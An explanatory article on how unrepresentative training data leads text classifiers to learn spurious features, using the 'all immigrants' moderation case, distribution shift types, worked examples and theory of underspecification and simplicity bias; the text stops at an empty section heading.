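# Spurious features in text classifiers: how unrepresentative training data produces unreliable classification

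## How a text classifier learns from a sample, and how the sample can mislead it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, platforms use them to find abusive posts, and market researchers use them to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers today learn from examples. People attach the right category, called the label, to thousands of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The procedure has no access to the reasons behind the labels, so it picks up any pattern that helps predict them, including patterns that exist only because of how someone assembled the examples. A spurious feature is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

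*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an OpenAI moderation system that scores text for hate, violence, self-harm and other undesired content. By deleting words from training texts and watching the score, the researchers found that the classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, although the phrase expresses no opinion about anybody. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were labeled "undesired" and 4 "safe". One of the undesired texts reads "D3ath to all immigrants." One of the safe ones warns that threatening to kill all immigrants will land the speaker in jail. A human reader finds the hatred of the undesired text in the misspelled "D3ath", but the classifier had apparently associated much of it with the words that all 21 texts share. Markov and colleagues offer the 17-to-4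 count only as a possible cause, and the model had also learned from many other texts.

The 21 examples came from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 3,728 short texts designed to test hate speech detectors. Most were generated from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name of one of seven groups, including immigrants, and 68.8% of the texts are hateful. This imbalance does no harm in a test, since the purpose is to find out which kinds of sentence a detector gets wrong. As training data, however, the collection is unrepresentative of how people write about immigrants, who appear in it mostly as targets of abuse. Röttger and colleagues suggested that developers could add such texts to their training data to repair known weaknesses, but warned that this might introduce other, unforeseen biases.

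### Standard training and the held-out test

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "all" is usually one token, while an odd string such as "D3ath" tends to split into several. The model converts the sequence of tokens into numbers, and then into a score for each category. OpenAI's moderation model produced eight scores. To build it, OpenAI took a GPT model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on labelled examples.

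The usual method for that step goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or simply standard training. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, write it as the search for the classifier *f* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label. The formula averages this penalty over all the examples. It has no term for why a text received its label, so a correlation the collectors created by accident counts as much as one that reflects the meaning of the words.

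A classifier whose only input is whether a text contains "all immigrants" must give all 21 example texts the same probability *p* of being hateful. Under the most common loss function, each of the 17 hateful texts adds −log p to the loss, and each of the 4 harmless ones adds −log(1 − p). The total, −17 log p − 4 log(1 − p), is smallest when 17/p = 4/(1 − p), which gives p = 17/21, or about 0.81. If the classifier flags every text with a probability above one half, it will therefore flag any text containing the phrase.

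A real model also sees the rest of the sentence and can do better than this, but whether it does depends partly on how hard the rest is to learn. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that standard training will favour a spurious attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the genuine signal. That is plausibly the case here, because the phrase has the same spelling in every example, whereas the hatred appears as "klll" in one text, "D3ath" in another and "repulsive" in a third. Researchers call a spurious feature a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. The evidence that this model had learned a shortcut is its high score for the bare phrase, since the count of 17 to 4 describes only the data.

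Developers normally check a classifier by setting aside some of the labelled texts before training and measuring how many of them it classifies correctly. This measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out examples that came about in the same way as the training data. The check is good at exposing a model that has only memorised its training texts, but it is close to useless against the fault in the OpenAI case. A random split leaves the same skewed pattern in both the training and held-out texts, so about four in five of the held-out texts with the phrase would also be hateful, and a model that relied on the phrase would score higher as a result. Exposing the fault requires measuring out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on examples drawn differently from the training data.

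Röttger and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, a language model then in wide use, on two collections of tweets. On held-out tweets, the versions scored 70.8 and 70.3 on macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. On the harmless texts in HateCheck, they were right only 36.0% and 48.5% of the time. F1 and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the held-out scores did not reveal that the models would label most of these harmless texts as hateful. In the same year, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reported that a conventional classifier's accuracy fell by 10% to 37% on texts that people had rewritten to reverse the label. These models are old, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, still lists reduced performance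 on data unlike the training data among their current limitations.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the pattern of texts and labels from which the training examples came. A distribution shift is any difference between that pattern and the texts and labels that the classifier meets in use. Statisticians sort shifts by writing X for the text and Y for the label and splitting their joint probability in two ways:

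P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given the text, and P(X | Y) is the probability of a text given its label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, defines the three usual kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of texts P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Markov and colleagues encountered something close to this when building OpenAI's moderation system. Public collections of labelled text consist largely of short items from places such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while the company's own traffic contained much longer texts, often prompts with several worked examples. A threat should get the same label in either setting, but a classifier trained only on fifteen-word threats has little basis for recognising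 one in the middle of a long prompt. The team observed that models trained on the public collections did not perform well on the traffic, and attributed this to the difference between the sources.

Label shift is a change in the label proportions P(Y), with P(X | Y) fixed. Hateful posts look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. For example, HateCheck is 68.8% hateful, while a random sample of OpenAI's traffic contained 0.17% hateful content. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a balanced set of 1,000 posts, it flags 450 hateful posts and 25 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. On 100,000 posts of which 0.17% are hateful, the same classifier flags 153 hateful posts and nearly 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its flags are correct.

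Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X) while the mix of texts stays the same, so the same text now deserves a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when people define the classes relative to some frame of reference. Moderation rules are one such frame. One of the tweet collections that Röttger and colleagues used has separate labels for "hateful" and "offensive", and they treated tweets that were only offensive as not hateful. On a platform that bans offensive language in general, the same tweets would get the opposite label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a classifier tries to estimate.

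*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which deals with estimating how common a class is, points out that covariate shift and label shift can overlap. If each text fully determines its label, adding more hateful posts like those already in the data changes both P(X) and P(Y) but leaves P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) unchanged, so the change meets both definitions. The study removes the ambiguity by requiring that P(X | Y) also change in covariate shift. In deployment, several kinds of shift can also occur at once, as when OpenAI's traffic differed from the public data in its texts, label proportions and labelling rules.

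### Three origins of a spurious correlation

A spurious feature becomes harmful when a shift in the data weakens or reverses its link with the label. How that might happen depends on the link's source. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguished links created by a hidden common cause from those created by selection. Grunenwald and colleagues added cases in which the label produces the feature. Each source has a simple diagram in which an arrow means "influences".

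Labelling a text can add words to it, which a classifier then learns to use as a feature. For example, a support desk's software might add the words "priority queue" to a message as soon as a member of staff marks it urgent. A classifier trained on the stored messages will learn that these two words predict urgency perfectly. But new messages don't contain the words, because nobody has marked those messages yet, so the classifier can't use its most predictive feature.

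Grunenwald and colleagues built an artificial example of a spurious feature using Amazon book reviews, where the task was to tell helpful reviews from unhelpful ones. They inserted "moon" or "sun" throughout each review, and the inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. In the final test, it always pointed to the wrong label. Standard training reached 81.4% accuracy on data like the training set and 11.7% on the reversed test. A rule based only on the inserted word would have scored about 80% and 0%, so the classifier had evidently learned little else. The researchers made this failure somewhat more likely by corrupting a fifth of the training labels, to weaken the genuine signal, and by training only the last layer of the model, so their results don't show how badly standard training usually fails.

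A hidden cause can affect both the label and a feature that shapes the words in the text, which statisticians call confounding. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting helpfulness votes on reviews. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book reviews may also attract more votes. Cheerful language is then correlated with helpfulness across the whole collection because product type affects both, even if cheerfulness makes no difference within book reviews or within clothing reviews. If books were rare in the training data but are common where the classifier is used, the strength of the correlation changes.

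This example also shows why it is hard to settle whether a feature is spurious. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful, so part of the link between tone and votes can be genuine. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge this for each application. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute more strictly, as one that is not predictive of the label at all. Their definition is simpler, but it does not cover mixed cases like this one.

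**Label → inclusion in the sample ← feature.** Here the label and the feature don't influence each other and have no common cause, but both affect whether a text enters the sample. Suppose, again following Veitch and colleagues, that a training set of film reviews covers only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies attract that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do. Horror films in the sample therefore have high ratings, and the classifier learns to treat a word like "haunted" as a sign of praise. In use, it also has to classify reviews of the many bad horror films that never reached 100 reviews. Leaving those films out of the sample creates the correlation, even though every text is unaltered and correctly labeled.

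The "all immigrants" case resembles selection most closely. Röttger and colleagues wrote their texts instead of picking them from a larger stock, but the effect on a training set is similar. It has many hostile sentences about immigrants and few ordinary ones. The pattern could also be due to chance. Ye and colleagues list sampling noise among the causes of spurious correlations, and 21 examples is few enough that the count needs a statistical test before anyone relies much on it.

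### A worked example of selection

A hypothetical archive holds 2,000 forum posts, half of them hateful. The word "immigrants" appears in 400 of the 1,000 hateful posts and 400 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so it carries no information about the label. A team building a training set of 1,000 posts searches for "immigrants" because it expects to find hateful posts that way. It keeps the 400 hateful posts from the 800 results and adds 100 hateful posts found in other ways. It takes the 500 harmless posts mainly from boards about cooking and sport, where the word is rare.

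| Posts kept, out of posts in the archive | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "immigrants" | 400 of 400 | 50 of 400 |
| Does not contain it | 100 of 600 | 450 of 600 |

In the archive, half of the posts containing the word are hateful, but in the training set 400 out of 450 are, or 89%. A rule that flags every post containing the word and passes the rest classifies 400 hateful and 450 harmless training posts correctly, an accuracy of 85%. If the team holds back a random fifth of its posts as a test, accuracy on them should again be roughly 85%. On the whole archive of 2,000 posts, the rule gets 400 hateful and 600 harmless posts right, an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy could be even lower on a forum where migrants exchange practical advice. If the word occurs there in 80% of harmless posts and 10% of hateful ones, and the two classes are again equal in size, accuracy falls to 15%.

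Half the posts are hateful in both the training set and the archive, so label shift does not contribute to the collapse. (Veitch and colleagues also hold label proportions fixed in their analysis, because a change in them would affect a classifier's errors even without a spurious correlation.) No post has changed its label either. For someone who reads whole posts, only the mix of texts differs between the two sets, but for a rule that looks at a single word, the relation between input and label has changed. Posts containing that word are 89% hateful in the training set and 50% hateful in the archive.

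A classifier that also reads the rest of the post can still be misled by the word. Suppose it can detect a genuine signal of hostility that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the post contains the word. In the training set, the word is eight times as common among hateful posts as among harmless ones (80% against 10%), while a reading of "not hostile" is four times as common among harmless posts. When a post contains the word but reads as not hostile, the odds are therefore 8 to 4, or two to one, that it is hateful. When a post lacks the word but reads as hostile, the same calculation gives a probability of hate of about 47%. The classifier with the lowest average loss on this sample therefore follows the word whenever the two signals disagree, and makes the same decisions as the one-word rule. In the archive it scores 50%, whereas the hostility signal alone would have scored 80%.

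The damage is easier to see when the data is split into groups of examples that share a label and either all contain or all lack a given feature. The table has four such groups. The one-word rule misclassifies every harmless post that contains "immigrants", even in the training set, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. These errors have little effect on average training accuracy because the group makes up only 50 of the 1,000 training posts, but it makes up one in five posts in the archive.

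## Theory: why labels alone do not say which words matter

In the forum example, using the word "immigrants" raised accuracy on the training sample, so standard training favored it. A classifier can also learn to rely on a spurious feature that doesn't improve its accuracy. When two features predict the training labels equally well, the labels don't determine which one the classifier uses. That depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training procedure.

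### Two rules that agree on every training text

A hypothetical shop wants to separate complaints from thank-you notes. It labels 1,000 messages, half of them complaints. Every complaint happens to contain both "broken" and "refund", and no thank-you note contains either word. Flagging messages with "broken" and flagging messages with "refund" both classify all 1,000 correctly, so testing on a held-out fifth cannot distinguish the two rules. Then one customer writes "Thanks for the quick refund" and another writes "My lamp arrived broken, please send a new one". The "broken" rule classifies both messages correctly, and the "refund" rule gets both wrong. Anyone who knows how people use the two words could have predicted this, but the labelled messages give no reason to prefer either rule. Another 100,000 messages with the same pattern would not help, but a few labelled messages containing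 only one of the two words would.

Suppose the classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is 1 if the message contains "broken" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for "refund". If the two words always appear together in the training messages, x₁ equals x₂ in each one, and the score depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) therefore produce the same scores and the same loss on those messages. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in small steps that lower the loss. The steps for w₁ and w₂ are always equal, so training never changes the difference between their random starting values.

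The way software represents the words can matter even more. If both weights start at zero and the software codes the presence of "refund" as 10 instead of 1, each training step changes w₂ ten times as much as w₁. Each unit of w₂ then moves the score ten times as far, so "refund" ends up with a hundred times the influence of "broken", although both words still predict the labels perfectly.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with equally good results on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with structural failure, in which the spurious feature improves in-distribution accuracy, so the best classifier for the sample has to use it. The forum example is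 a structural failure and the shop example is underspecified. Repeated training runs on the same data should go wrong in the same way if the failure is structural, whereas runs with equal test scores can behave quite differently in use if the task is underspecified.

D'Amour and colleagues give a simple illustration using an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.4 per day with a five-day infection gives 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.3 with a ten-day infection. In the simulation, some parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the arbitrary starting value for D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

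To look for the same effect in text models, the researchers trained BERT from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and then adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models performed about equally well, and their scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked, for many professions, whether a model rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They compared the difference between the two ratings with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. A model's test score was a poor guide to its reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of only 0.21 between the two.

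They found a similar pattern in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, but results varied widely on tests in which familiar shortcuts give the wrong answer. These results show that something like the tie in the shop example happens in real training runs, although BERT is an old model and the figures don't show how much current models vary.

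Simpler models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so consistently that one can stand in for another, much as "broken" and "refund" could, and each predictor used a different selection of such variants. All 1,000 performed similarly on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135.

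Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, treat underspecification as a shortage of information in the training set and try to measure it. They train one model on a list of suspected shortcuts, such as the frequency of punctuation, and another on the full text. They then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. A large difference means that predicting the labels takes much more information than the shortcuts provide. If the shop listed "refund" as a shortcut, both models could fit every label with that word alone, so both losses and their difference could fall to zero. The measure is limited because somebody has to name the shortcuts beforehand, and because its derivation assumes that they are statistically independent of the rest of the text, which they plainly are not in the shop's messages.

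### How selective collection makes a word predictive

Exact ties are unusual. More often, the people who collect texts introduce a weaker correlation without noticing. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes this with a small probability model. The model starts from an ideal source in which no single word carries information about the label, so half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. An annotator draws a review from this source. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the annotator rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. The annotator keeps all other reviews.

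Suppose *r* is 0.2 and the annotator draws 1,000 reviews containing the word. All 500 positive ones stay in the dataset, and about 100 of the 500 negative ones drop out. Of the 900 that remain, 500 are positive, which is a share of 0.556. In general,

P(positive | word) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The replacement draws pass through the same filter, so they leave this share unchanged. The probability is 0.5 when *r* is 0 and rises to 1 when the annotator rejects every such review. In the forum example, the team kept 50 of the 400 harmless posts containing "immigrants", so *r* was 0.875. The formula gives 1/(2 − 0.875) ≈ 0.889, which matches the 89% found by counting the posts.

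Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half. If *n* reviews contain the word and *p* is the true probability that such a review is labelled positive, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. At *p* = 0.556, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for 100 reviews and 0.005 for 10,000. With 100 reviews, an observed share of 0.556 could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is about eleven standard deviations above one half. The extra data only makes the bias easier to detect, both for a statistician and for a training procedure. Gardner and colleagues based a statistical test on this reasoning and ran it on real corpora.

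Small biases, such as a share of 0.556, can combine into a large one. Suppose each of ten such words independently leads an annotator to discard a negative review with probability *r* = 0.2. A negative review containing all ten is then kept with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, whereas a positive one is always kept. If the combination was equally common among positive and negative reviews in the source, about 90% of the kept reviews with all ten words will be positive. A check only for words with an extreme share would miss all ten.

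Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ. If half of them reject negative reviews with "amazing" and the other half reject positive reviews with "amazing" equally often, the pooled share returns to 0.5. It stays at 0.556 if they all have the same habit, which is likely when the habit comes from common usage or shared instructions. Gardner and colleagues offer this part of their analysis as intuition, without a proof. The model is meant to approximate the result of many kinds of bias, and they don't claim that annotators literally draw and reject texts. The approximation is good enough to show why adding annotators does not by itself remove the bias.

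### The dispute over what "spurious" means

The model is based on the assumption that a word on its own should carry no information about the label. Gardner and colleagues call such tasks competency problems and argue that language understanding consists of them. It follows that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise. They reason that a competent reader knows "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and would never judge by the word alone. They accept that a company sorting film reviews would do well to use the correlation, but they object to treating its success as evidence that a machine understands how people express opinions.

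Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this definition puts two different relationships under one name. A word is informative if knowing that it is present changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing that word would leave the label as it was. In a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, a sentence names a dish, then says "was" or "wasn't", then gives an adjective. Pizza and sushi are equally common, and so are praise and criticism. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise:

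P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" in a review would not change the sentiment. In other data, α could be −0.6, and a classifier that had learned to rely on "pizza" would then be using a cue that is wrong 80% of the time. This is the clearest case of a spurious feature, and Gardner and Eisenstein agree on it.

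They part ways over the rest of the sentence. Suppose reviewers use negation exactly half the time:

| The dish ... | Sentiment | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive | 25% |
| was disappointing | Negative | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | Negative | 25% |

Half the reviews with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word predicts sentiment by itself. Yet changing either one reverses the sentiment of any review in the table. The dataset satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition for these words, but a model still has to use both to classify the reviews correctly.

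Real reviewers use negation much less often. If they use it in 5% of both positive and negative reviews, 95% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. The word is then spurious by Gardner and colleagues' definition, although no annotator introduced a bias and its meaning has not changed. Eisenstein concludes that the condition will almost never hold in natural text, because each addition to the grammar adds another balance that has to be exact. An informative word is therefore only a candidate for a spurious feature. To decide whether it is one, somebody has to know how changing the word would affect the label, and counts of words and labels do not show this.

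Veitch and colleagues make invariance a requirement on the classifier. They write X(z) for the text as it would have read if some property Z, such as its tone, had taken the value z. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to that property if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values. Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check the equation directly. The researchers instead work out which statistical pattern an invariant classifier must show, and the answer depends on how the labels arose. Readers who vote on a review's helpfulness respond to the text, so the text influences the label. If a hidden common cause links tone to votes, an invariant classifier must predict "helpful" equally often for cheerful and gloomy reviews. A reviewer who writes to explain a star rating starts from the label, so the label influences the text. In that case, an invariant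 classifier's predictions must be unrelated to the property among reviews with the same rating.

These two requirements usually conflict. Suppose 80% of cheerful texts and 40% of gloomy ones have the positive label. A classifier that reproduces every label meets the requirement for ratings, because all texts with the same label get the same prediction. It fails the one for votes, because it predicts "positive" twice as often for cheerful texts. The same texts and labels can thus require different classifiers, depending on how the data came about, which the dataset does not record. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, Veitch and colleagues found that training with the wrong requirement could make a model more sensitive to changes of tone than training with none. Even the right requirement can make predictions less accurate everywhere, because an invariant classifier also has to ignore any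 genuine link between tone and helpfulness.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that invariance is also the wrong goal for a word such as "not". They describe each feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change a text's label, given that the text contains the feature and has a particular label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature would produce that label, given that the text lacks the feature and has a different label. Both probabilities are zero for the film title "Titanic" when the label is the sentiment of a review. In natural language inference, "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, since "The differential will not grow" may stop contradicting an earlier sentence if "not" is removed. It is seldom sufficient, because adding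 "not" to an arbitrary sentence does not reliably create a contradiction.

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. By this measure nearly every word is spurious to some degree, as they admit, so their scheme relies mostly on necessity to make useful distinctions between features. They tested the distinction on RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. In one experiment they added two exclamation marks to inference examples, balanced the labels, and trained the model only on examples with the marks. It did about equally well on examples without them. In another experiment, the feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. They again balanced the labels and trained only on high-overlap examples, but this time the model did poorly on low-overlap ones. Balancing had removed the correlation, but the two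 groups require different skills. Recognizing that "the whole week" implies "the entire week" requires knowledge of synonyms, while recognizing that a man in northern Canada lives somewhere cold requires knowledge of the world. When the researchers erased the information about overlap from the model's internal representation, its accuracy dropped sharply, whereas erasing the information about exclamation marks did little harm.

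Joshi and colleagues present this as an objection to Gardner's view, which they take to forbid any reliance on a single word. That reading seems too strong. Gardner and colleagues restrict how often a word goes with a label, and Eisenstein's four sentences meet that restriction even though no model could classify them without "wasn't". The real disagreement is over correlations that come from ordinary usage, such as "delicious" with praise. Someone testing comprehension has reason to remove them. Someone who wants a reliable classifier needs to know whether they will hold in the new setting, and the correlation for "delicious" is much more likely to hold than the one for "pizza".

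The choice of which features should matter affects how to test a model. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. Changing a film title is an invariance test, while adding or removing "not" is a sensitivity test. Somebody has to choose the features before running either test, because the labels do not determine them.

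### Why training favours easy features

When more than one feature fits the labels, neural networks such as BERT tend to rely on the simplest, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. A simple feature and a complex one can both predict the label perfectly. For the simple feature, all positive examples lie above a threshold and all negative ones below it, so one cut separates them. For the complex feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

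After training networks on artificial data with both simple and complex features, the researchers shuffled features among the examples to see which the networks used. Shuffling the simple feature cut accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. The networks were large enough to combine the features and would have been more robust if they had, but they used only the simplest. In a further experiment, the simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The networks still relied on it, even though the complex features allowed 100% accuracy.

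Shah and colleagues worked with number sequences and composite images, and they only conjecture that their result holds more widely, but it carries over naturally to Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. A single threshold is enough to detect "pizza", but sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective together. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, "wasn't delicious" and "was disappointing" are negative, and no single straight boundary separates the two pairs. If 95% of the pizza reviews in a training set were positive and 95% of the sushi reviews negative, a network with a strong simplicity bias might never learn how negation works.

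Gardner and colleagues raise a similar concern using sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that would reverse its label. In the toy grammar, changing the verb or the adjective reverses the true sentiment, so the true rule has a sensitivity of two, while a rule based on the dish has a sensitivity of one. A pair of reviews that differ in a single word and have opposite labels shows that the true rule is sensitive to that word. Such pairs are extremely rare in a random sample because there are so many possible texts. Without them, a low-sensitivity rule may fit the whole sample, and a learner biased toward such rules will tend to choose it even if the true rule is more sensitive.

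Proofs of simplicity bias cover much smaller networks than the ones in use. Shah and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single stage of processing between input and output, on data with one simple feature, one slightly more complex feature and random noise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such work had no general definition of a feature, and supplied one, again for a single hidden layer. The bias can also do harm when a dataset has no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group than another, even in balanced data, because that group's examples are more complex for that model.

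### A perfect feature that training passes over

Even a model that only adds up weighted features can prefer a shortcut to a perfect alternative. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed data in which the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each example is a list of *d* numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

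The first entry is the shortcut, a value *z* that equals the label in 90% of the training examples, scaled up by a factor *B*. The second entry is the label, so a classifier that used only this entry would never make a mistake. The remaining entries, δ, are random noise. With *B* = 10, *d* = 300 and 1,000 training examples, the trained classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where they matched and about 30% of the others.

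An example's margin is its label multiplied by the classifier's score, so a large margin means a confident correct answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, keeps falling as margins grow, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right. Earlier mathematical work showed that training then moves towards the classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights. That classifier does not necessarily use the most reliable feature.

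A calculation based on the construction in Puli and colleagues' proof compares the total squared weight needed to use the perfect feature with that needed to use the shortcut. Suppose there are 20,000 training examples with *d* = 10,000 entries each, the shortcut's values are *B* = 100 times larger than the perfect feature's, and the shortcut is wrong in only ten examples. The perfect feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared weight is 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.01, or 0.0001 when squared, but it leaves the ten exceptions with a margin of −1. The classifier can raise each of those margins by the required 2 by memorising the noise that distinguishes that example. For *k* exceptions this adds about 4*k*/*d* to the total, here 0.004. The memorised noise slightly disturbs the other margins, but even with a generous allowance for that, the shortcut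 and the memorised noise together need far less total squared weight than the perfect feature.

The theorem requires that exceptions make up fewer than a tenth of the training examples, that the number of entries be large relative to the number of exceptions, and that *B* exceed a threshold that depends on both. Under these conditions, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the perfect feature does, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n) for *n* training examples. The theorem does not specify the constants in these conditions, so it cannot be used to check whether a particular dataset meets them. In the experiment, about a tenth of the training examples were exceptions, which is at the edge of the permitted range.

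The factor *B* also assumes part of what we want to explain. Puli and colleagues included it to reflect the common observation that networks learn shortcuts first. The theorem shows why this early advantage can last to the end of training, long after the loss has fallen almost to zero. It does not explain why one word should be easier for a language model to use than another.

A second theorem shows that the training preference is at fault. If a classifier must give all training examples exactly the same margin, and there are more examples than entries, it will use only the perfect feature. The shortcut cannot meet this condition, because it raises the margins of the examples it fits and lowers those of the exceptions. Unlike the shop's messages, the data therefore contained enough information to identify the better feature, but ordinary training did not use it. This remedy requires a feature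 that determines the label completely. Hair colour in a photograph may come close, but hate speech labels often depend on judgements about which annotators disagree.

### Whether size removes the problem

More data helps in only some of these cases. It does not help the shop as long as every new complaint contains both words, or when annotators go on rejecting the same texts. In the forum example, the signal of hostility is right only 80% of the time, so the best classifier for the sample would still use the word "immigrants" even with unlimited data from the same search. More data can help in Puli and colleagues' example. If the shortcut fails at a constant rate, each new batch of examples brings new exceptions, and memorising them takes larger weights as their number grows. If the number of entries stays fixed, memorising eventually takes larger weights than using the perfect feature, and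 the theorem no longer applies. The benefit depends on how many texts contradict the shortcut, and a large dataset can contain very few of them.

Larger models have a different problem. A model with more adjustable weights than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, so it is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this in a network whose first layer is random and whose second layer is trained. As the network and the dataset grow together, any two random first layers lead to the same in-distribution error. But for any one of these models, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects a model with a different random layer. Using a smaller model is not a general solution, because Puli and colleagues prove that their result can also hold when there are fewer weights than training examples.

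Developers now build most text classifiers from a language model already trained on a very large amount of general text, and none of these theorems covers that case. The earlier training can change which features are easy. A model trained on millions of negated sentences may handle "wasn't disappointing" as readily as it recognises "pizza", and simplicity bias would then do less damage. Joshi and colleagues hoped future work would show that large language models help, both for this reason and because such models can learn a task from a few examples or an instruction and so avoid much of the bias in a labelled training set. D'Amour and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since the random seed used in BERT's general training also affected which shortcuts the finished classifiers relied on. A larger model may have better features available, but if a shortcut fits the labels equally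 well, the labels still don't determine which the model will use.

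## What counts over the training data reveal

A developer can list candidates for spurious features before training any large model by counting which words appear unusually often with one label. Much of the research on such counts uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. Given the caption, one had to be definitely true (labeled entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Because the workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, the caption alone carries no information about the label. Ideally the hypothesis alone would carry none either, since the task is to judge how the two sentences relate.

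### Which words go with which label

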